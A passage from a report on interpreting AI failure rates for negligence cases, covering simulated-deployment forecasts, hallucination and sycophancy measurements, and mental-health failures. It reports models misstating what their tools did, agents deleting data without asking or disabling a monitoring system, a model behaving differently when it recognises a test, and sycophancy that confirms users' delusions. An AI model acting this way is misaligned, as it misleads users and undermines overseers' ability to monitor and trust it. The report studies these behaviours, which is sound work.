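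The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or about 7. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

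That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always common and others always rare, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues formally compared the simulation's forecasts with the previous model's rates and found no evidence that the simulation was better overall. It came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less, and nobody knows before release which categories will change. For a failure in which the model misstates what its tools did,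 the old rate was 65 per 100,000, the forecast was 198 and the actual rate was 207. A developer that relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold rise.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the browser misuse described earlier. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The old model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

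To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

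The timing of the forecasts would matter in court. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. After release it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 results above rest on the April forecasts and some later corrections. They are a fair test of the method, but only the March forecasts can show what OpenAI expected when it released the model. Those forecasts beat the estimates from difficult prompts in seven of nine categories, a margin that chance could explain (p = 0.13).

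The forecasts also exclude all the traffic that was excluded from the production rates described earlier, such as the API and Enterprise accounts. They further exclude OpenAI employees' chats and all models except the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. According to OpenAI, the method is not useful for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Simulating work with tools

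An agent is much harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step may depend on the contents of a file, a reply from a website or whether a server is down. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools in roughly 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. The simulator could see what the tools had returned in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to some network services. A judging model then tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

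Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the same approach on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 tasks (0.063%). For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 73 of the same tasks (0.135%).

The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of Astra's better behaviour might therefore have come from recognising the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This weakens that explanation but cannot rule out awareness that did not appear in the reasoning. The comparison between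 the two models is probably more reliable than either model's rate, and both rates come from the work of OpenAI employees, whose tasks may differ greatly from those of customers.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Claimants, regulators and academics do not have OpenAI's conversation logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users had free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in these conversations, then compared the failure rates with OpenAI's private figures.

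For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of 11. Across the three models in Williams and colleagues' study, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. But the WildChat forecasts were right only 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given failure. An outside expert could use such a forecast to argue that a failure occurs in roughly one reply in a thousand rather than one in a million. The forecast would not settle whether one product is safer than another in a particular respect.

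The method is much weaker for failures tied to tools and long tasks. More WildChat data would not fix that, because WildChat records chats rather than this kind of work. Better public data is starting to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 sessions by the research group Transluce, drew on SWE-chat, a public set of real coding-agent sessions. Nobody has yet checked forecasts from such data against a developer's private rates, the way Sheahan and Carroll checked forecasts from WildChat.

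One of their results gives some support to conventional tests. They had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from each of 15 models, made by four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to draw out serious misconduct. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. Elicited tests may therefore be able to rank models overall even when their rates are useless as deployment rates, which would matter if a court compared a developer with its competitors. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from OpenAI, its own developer, among others, though replacing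 it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the order.

### Rates that change with time and wording

Even a perfect forecast would describe the failure rate for only one period. When Williams and colleagues plotted production rates week by week, the rate of a typical failure varied more within a single model's deployment than between models. A change of model mattered more only among the largest swings. Users did not cause all of this variation, since OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those months.

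GPT-5.4's production rates come from two weeks in March 2026, beginning a week after release. They are good evidence about an injury in those weeks. If the injury happened in the autumn, a court should ask for the autumn rate, or at least some sign that the rate had been stable since March.

The rate also depends on how a user phrases a question and how often they ask it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Each of these models succeeded on at least one attempt in every group, so the failures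 came from inconsistency rather than from questions that were too hard for them.

Repeated use alone can greatly increase the chance of at least one error. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time, and a hundred times in a row about 5% of the time. A clinic that asks it a hundred such questions a day should expect at least one wrong answer nearly every day.

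These are not deployment rates either. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam has the same selection problem as OpenAI's difficult prompts. The errors were also concentrated in questions about what is in a picture, which produced 73% of the wrong answers. The overall score would therefore understate the error rate for a business that uses a model mainly to read photographs and overstate it for one that uses a model only for text.

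In a common courtroom demonstration, a company's expert may type the claimant's question into the model, get a correct answer and suggest that the failure was a fluke or never happened. Because the model's answers vary, a model that fails 3% of the time would still pass this demonstration 97 times in 100. To estimate the failure rate, the expert would have to ask the question many times, in the claimant's words and in other likely wordings, using the version the claimant used.

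## Hallucination: test rates and deployment rates

In the second half of 2025, published hallucination rates for the reasoning version of GPT-5 included 81%, 40% and 4.8%. The two high figures come from hard questions that the model had to answer from memory, and the low one from ordinary ChatGPT prompts with web browsing switched on. The three rates also have different denominators, so a lawyer who cites one has to explain what it is a percentage of.

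### Wrong answers and declined answers

SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. A model can get a question right, get it wrong or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the test to compare two small models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75%, and declined only 1%. Their accuracy was almost the same, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it rarely declined.

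The same results give three different error rates for each model:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

The middle row matters most to someone who has already received an answer. Declining so often made gpt-5-thinking-mini much safer overall, but its answers to these questions were still wrong more than half the time.

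OpenAI blames the guessing partly on how developers score their models. Most tests count only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" gets nothing. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, though it gives wrong answers nearly three times as often.

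A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model should guess whenever it is unsure. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. OpenAI wants the main tests to include such penalties, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

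OpenAI also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A developer that tells a court nothing could have prevented a false answer will have to address that statement. It can fairly reply that declining makes a model less useful, since few people would pay for an assistant that refuses half their questions. That loss of usefulness counts toward the burden in the Hand formula.

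### A test that penalises confident errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models have no access to the web or other tools. They lose one point for each wrong answer and are told that declining is better than answering wrongly.

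A grading model sorts the answers into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is too imprecise, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This conditional rate excludes correct answers from the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it does not get fully right.

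In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It answered 39% of all the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 49% of them. A claimant who told a court that GPT-5 "hallucinates 81% of the time" would badly misuse the figure. Grok 4, from xAI, had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so it was wrong on about 39% of all the questions.

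A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. In a September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The best large models have improved a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Carbon's two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement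 since GPT-5 is probably larger than the raw figures show.

None of these is a deployment rate. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. That difficulty probably makes the test rates higher than the rates in deployment. The instruction to decline when unsure probably makes them lower, because most users don't include one.

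### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web, and a grading model with its own web access checked their factual claims. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
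| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These figures are strictly test rates, although OpenAI labeled them "production traffic". OpenAI ran the new models on representative prompts for a system card it published on release day. Because the prompts were not chosen to cause errors, the figures are a much better guide to everyday use than SimpleQA, on which gpt-5-thinking was wrong 40% of the time without the web.

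Unlike the second column, the first counts minor errors as well as major ones. o3's responses averaged 7.7 correct claims, which implies roughly one incorrect claim per response, but only 22% of responses had a major error. A company defending o3 could say that most of the model's mistakes were trivial. It would then need to show that the mistakes the grader considered trivial were also trivial for the person who relied on the answer. A wrong date that is minor in a biography may be disastrous in advice about a filing deadline.

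The grader is another reason for caution, because people who independently checked claims it had extracted agreed with it only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. Even so, an error rate of 4.5% is hard to establish precisely when the grader and the people disagree about a quarter of the claims. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the same grader marked all four.

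OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, used the same kind of prompts to test GPT-5.2. According to the website Aigazine, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The rate for GPT-5 Thinking had risen from 4.8% in August, while its share of incorrect claims had fallen from 4.5% to 1.1%. The prompts, the grader or the model itself may have changed, though the model's name did not, so a court should compare only models that appear in the same card.

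OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a similar improvement over GPT-5.1, with 30% fewer responses containing errors when the models had a search tool and used maximum reasoning effort. A customer using a faster setting shouldn't expect the same rate.

### Newer models and a harder test

OpenAI's system cards for its newer models report error rates on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The card for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, says that OpenAI chose these conversations because they were especially likely to produce hallucinations, and that they are not representative of traffic. Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did substantially better than Sol.

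Like the jailbreak set described earlier, this test slightly favours new models, as the blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*. It also leaves out errors that users believed, because people who are taken in by a false statement usually can't flag it. Those people are more likely to bring a claim than people who noticed the error.

OpenAI published a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it twice. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and was back at 4.2% by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is nearly as large as the 4.2% itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel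 and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card barely described the test and did not give the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how precise the figure is.

### Why "fabricated facts" are much rarer

Williams and colleagues' figure of 322 "fabricated facts" per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses is far lower than these error rates because it includes only false statements that the model's private reasoning contradicted.

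The two kinds of figure for GPT-5.2 show how much that restriction matters. Williams and colleagues found 268 fabricated facts per 100,000 responses in real use. At the rate Aigazine reports, about 5,800 of every 100,000 responses to representative prompts would contain a major error, roughly 22 times as many. Adding a related category barely narrows the gap. "Conceals uncertainty", in which a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain, occurred about 247 times per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. Even if the two categories never overlapped, they would cover less than 0.6% of its responses.

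The narrower figure also has weaknesses. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. The rate can also fall without any improvement in accuracy if a model reveals less in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The figures can also be miscopied. Williams and colleagues first recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 and later corrected it to 268.

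In a negligence case over a false answer, the relevant rate is how often the product gives users false information of the kind that caused the harm. A defendant may be tempted to cite the 0.3% instead, but that is the wrong figure because a claimant doesn't have to prove that the model's reasoning contained the truth.

### Law and medicine

A model's overall hallucination rate can be a poor guide to its rate in a particular profession. In Jackson and colleagues' results, the top-ranked models across the six subject areas came from three different developers. The legal questions can be very specific, such as which Privy Council case from 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. A model without access to a legal database has to recall the case, decline to answer or make something up.

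Hallucination rates look much lower for ordinary legal questions when the model can browse. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports a rate below 1% on representative prompts in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. If that rate is a share of claims, as in the GPT-5 card, the chance that a whole document contains an error is higher. For example, if 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a legal memo with 30 factual claims has about a 26% chance of at least one error. The prompts also came from ChatGPT's users in general, whose questions may be easier to look up than a litigator's.

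Some newer tests score the document as a whole, which is closer to how a client experiences a hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs one such test, a 120-task version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. The tasks cover 24 areas of practice, and a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Error rates depend on the model as well as on web access. On tests in the GPT-5 card that asked for biographies and detailed explanations, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with browsing on or off. OpenAI notes in the same card that many requests through its API do not use browsing. Before relying on a rate measured with browsing, a law firm or hospital that buys a product built on the API should therefore find out whether the product browses the web.

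Medical test scores measure more than hallucination. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations, scores each response against criteria written by doctors. Astra scored 36.6 out of 100 on the hard version and 95.5 on the version called HealthBench Consensus. Subtracting either score from 100 does not give the percentage of false answers, because a response can lose points by leaving out useful advice. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, so a long response can lose points without containing an error. An omission can injure a patient just as a false statement can, but a case about an invented drug interaction needs a rate for invented facts.

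### Counting court filings

The public usually hears about invented citations in court filings as a count. A court can't work out a rate from that count without knowing how many filings lawyers wrote with AI help. Suppose a list contains 1,000 filings with invented citations from one year. Those filings would be 1% of the total if lawyers used AI models to help write 100,000 filings that year, but 0.01% if they used them for 10 million.

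The list also leaves out most of the model's failures. A filing appears on it only if the model invented a citation, the lawyer failed to remove it, and somebody noticed and recorded it. If a model invented a citation in 2% of drafts, lawyers caught 95% of those, and opponents or judges spotted half of the rest, the model would fail in 2,000 of every 100,000 drafts. Only 50 would reach the list, so the count would reflect lawyers' checking more than the model's failure rate.

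A growing list does not prove that models are getting worse. If the number of listed filings doubles while AI-assisted filings triple, the rate has fallen by a third. Judges may also have become more alert to the problem. A researcher could estimate the rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from one court. That would give the share of all filings that contain invented citations and, if lawyers had to disclose their use of a model, the share of AI-assisted filings that do.

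Even without a denominator, the count can prove that the risk was known. It also shows that lawyers miss the failure, which no test of a model alone can establish. That may be all a court needs in a case against a lawyer, who could have looked up the citation in a few minutes. A claim against the developer is harder to support with a count. Changing the model is a greater burden than checking a citation, so the court will need some idea of how often the failure happens.

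### Published rates and their denominators

The first nine rows of this table show test rates. The last two show deployment rates, but they count only false statements that the model's reasoning contradicted.

| Measure | Model | Date | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no web access | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Aug 2025 | 26% | All questions |
| SimpleQA, no web access | o4-mini | Aug 2025 | 75% | All questions |
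| AA-Omniscience, no tools | GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 81% | Questions not answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, no tools | Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | 4% | Questions not answered correctly |
| Major errors, representative prompts, browsing | gpt-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | 4.8% | Responses |
| Major errors, representative prompts, browsing | gpt-5-main | Aug 2025 | 11.6% | Responses |
| Major errors, representative prompts, browsing | o3 | Aug 2025 | 22.0% | Responses |
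| Major errors, representative prompts, browsing | GPT-4o | Aug 2025 | 20.6% | Responses |
| Major errors, representative prompts | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | 5.8% | Responses |
| Fabricated facts in ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | 0.27% | Responses |
| Fabricated facts in ChatGPT | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Mar 2026 | 0.32% | Responses |

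## Sycophancy: test rates and deployment rates

A grader can often check a suspected hallucination against the facts. Sycophancy is harder to count, because a model that agrees with its user may be agreeing with someone who is right. Researchers therefore need a baseline to compare the reply with, and the rate depends heavily on which one they choose. The baseline might be the model's answer before the user objected, other people's opinion of the same situation, or the model's answer to a user who gave no hint of what they wanted to hear.

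### Pushing back on an answer

In a pushback test, the model answers a question, the tester objects, and the model answers again. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models, Qwen and Llama. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led Qwen to the right answer only 12.5% of the time and Llama 14.0%. These rates apply only when someone objects, since a user who accepts a correct answer never triggers the failure.

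The rate also depends on what the tester says. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same exchanges with and without the user's objection, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models. On moral dilemmas, gpt-5-mini changed its answer more often than in the control by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and by 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points with the confident objection and 22 with the mild one. An expert could therefore make either model look more sycophantic than the other by choosing which objection to use.

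Some flips are improvements. When challenged on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion, mostly without showing any new working. A single flip rate would count both models' changes alike, so a court should ask how often a model abandons correct answers. An accuracy score can't substitute for that rate, because seven leading models in *Who Flips?* (2026) differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers even when their accuracy was similar.

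A user with a difficult question may also face a much higher rate of sycophancy than the published average. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral questions repeatedly to see where its answers were divided. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 flipped its answer 25.5 percentage points more often across all 240 dilemmas, but 91.7 points more often on the ten where it was most divided.

### Asking for a verdict on one's own conduct

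Many personal questions have no correct answer for a model to abandon, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used other people's judgement as the standard. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and kept only those where the voters had said yes. On average, eleven models said the writer had not behaved badly in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, so the 51% applies only to users whom a crowd would blame and doesn't show that half of all advice is sycophantic.

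In the same study, the models endorsed the user's action in 47% of replies to statements describing potentially harmful behaviour, counting only replies that clearly took a side. The median model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so explicit endorsements would make up roughly 10% of the total. Cheng and colleagues argue that a neutral answer can endorse an action by implication, and they report that their findings held when they included such answers.

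In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. This is useful evidence on causation, but reluctance to repair a relationship falls far short of an injury that a court would compensate.

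### The user's wording and the model's memory

Small changes in a user's phrasing can affect sycophancy more than the choice of model does. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job. The models agreed 41% of the time when the user ended with "right?" and 68% of the time when the user ended with "maybe?". When the user said they had already settled on an option, agreement was 24 points higher on average than for a neutral question, and it was higher in 105 of the 106 models.

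Both options were always defensible, so agreeing was not in itself a mistake, but the answers changed with the user's wording even when the facts stayed the same. Many newer models had become less likely to agree when the user wrote "right?", but they were still inconsistent across wordings. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?". A developer that tested only "right?" could conclude that it had fixed the problem.

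*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations, each worded eight ways. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more sycophantic, while telling them to judge independently tended to make them less so. Models may therefore agree most with users in distress, who most need to hear disagreement.

Most of these tests begin with a fresh conversation, but a regular user may have months of history with a model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people, about 90 queries each, and added that history to new requests for personal advice. A memory profile, a summary of what the model has learned about the user, increased sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For these three models the profile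 had a larger effect than the full history, so length alone can't explain the increase. Sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout rose 25% with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. An expert who tests the claimant's question in a new account therefore leaves out the claimant's history with the model, which may have affected the answer.

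### Scoring replies, and the GPT-4o update

A third kind of test scores ordinary replies for flattery or excessive agreement. People can do the scoring. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), just under 300 participants in each of three studies judged chatbot conversations. Developers usually have a model do the scoring instead.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. That May, the company said that the update had done well in its usual tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, OpenAI reported that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

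Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, which may help explain the trial. Users can like a model because it is sycophantic, so their approval is poor evidence of reasonable care. Good results on other tests also prove little about sycophancy if nobody measured it.

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. It then compared the GPT-5 models with GPT-4o offline, on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040 (lower is better). The score reflects the level of sycophancy, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5% of replies were sycophantic.

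In an early comparison on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen by 64%, so the test predicted the change in deployment well. But OpenAI's system card gives only the relative change in deployment, not the rates themselves. A court applying the Hand formula would need those rates, because a 75% fall could be from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 0.2% to 0.05%.

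### 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader problem in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They say that a conversation has *disempowerment potential* if it could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. At the severe level, as Anthropic defines it, the AI's role has become so extensive that the user's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised". The grading model worked from more specific descriptions:

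| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. For beliefs, the mild level covers ordinary sycophancy and leaving a small factual error uncorrected.

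The first row describes something the model did wrong, while the other two describe how heavily a user relied on Claude, which can happen even when the advice is good. The first row's rate, 1 in 1,300, is therefore the closest of the three to a failure rate, but it mixes sycophancy with hallucination. Sharma and colleagues found, however, that sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs. In the worst examples, Claude answered claims of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED".

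Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the grader could rate a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate, and the two would still count as agreeing. The severe rates could therefore be noticeably wrong despite this agreement.

The rates were much higher in personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues put the share with moderate or severe potential at about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and about 5% for society and culture. Anthropic's chart shows slightly higher figures, including about 9.5% for relationships. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had a rate near zero, which lowered the average. The 8% is not directly comparable to the 1 in 1,300, because the 8% includes moderate cases and the 1 in 1,300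 does not.

None of these figures measures injuries, because the researchers saw only the conversations, and a conversation that could mislead someone may have had no effect. Sharma and colleagues note that a doctor's influence over a patient creates the same potential, even when the doctor uses it well. They also looked for signs of actual effects, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600).

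Those figures probably understate how often users were misled, since most people who regret following advice won't return to the chat to say so. But they probably overstate how often users suffered legal damage, because the consequences included cancelled subscriptions and awkward messages to former partners as well as financial losses and harm to health.

Complaints would not have revealed the problem either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's values or scripts, but users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favorably.

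### Requests for personal advice

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy itself in real use. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

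Requests for guidance made up about 6% of the conversations, so the 9% sycophancy rate among them amounts to roughly 0.5% of all conversations. The 25% rate for relationship questions is much closer to the risk for someone asking whether to leave a partner. Unlike the 51% from the Reddit test, it covers everyone who asked about relationships, whether or not they were at fault.

The pushback tests have some bearing on real use. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships (21%). These figures do not prove that pushback caused the sycophancy, since users may push back more on questions where Claude is already prone to it.

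Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models. In relationship conversations where earlier versions had already been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This test elicits sycophancy by making the new model continue those conversations, so the deployment rate may not have halved.

### Users in distress

The most serious allegations about sycophancy, including those in lawsuits over suicides, concern people who were already unwell. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently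 put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The percentages would then represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

These figures estimate users' condition, so a person who describes a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% even if ChatGPT responds perfectly. The figures can help show that OpenAI knew vulnerable people were using its product, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT failed them.

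Williams and colleagues count a mental-health failure when the model mirrors, reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. They count an emotional-reliance failure when it encourages harmful dependency or exclusivity, or manipulates the user. The table shows the failure rates they measured for GPT-5.4 beside OpenAI's estimates.

| Concern | Weekly users showing signs, Oct 2025 | Messages showing signs, Oct 2025 | GPT-5.4 failures, Mar 2026 |
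|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 10 per 100,000 | 5.2 per 100,000 turns |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 30 per 100,000 | 32.1 per 100,000 turns |

The last two columns can't be combined into a failure rate, because their figures come from different months, models and samples of users, and use different definitions. A model can also encourage dependency in someone who has shown no sign of it. Dividing the last column by the one before it would imply that ChatGPT fails about half the people who show signs of psychosis, but the same division gives a failure rate of 107% in the second row.

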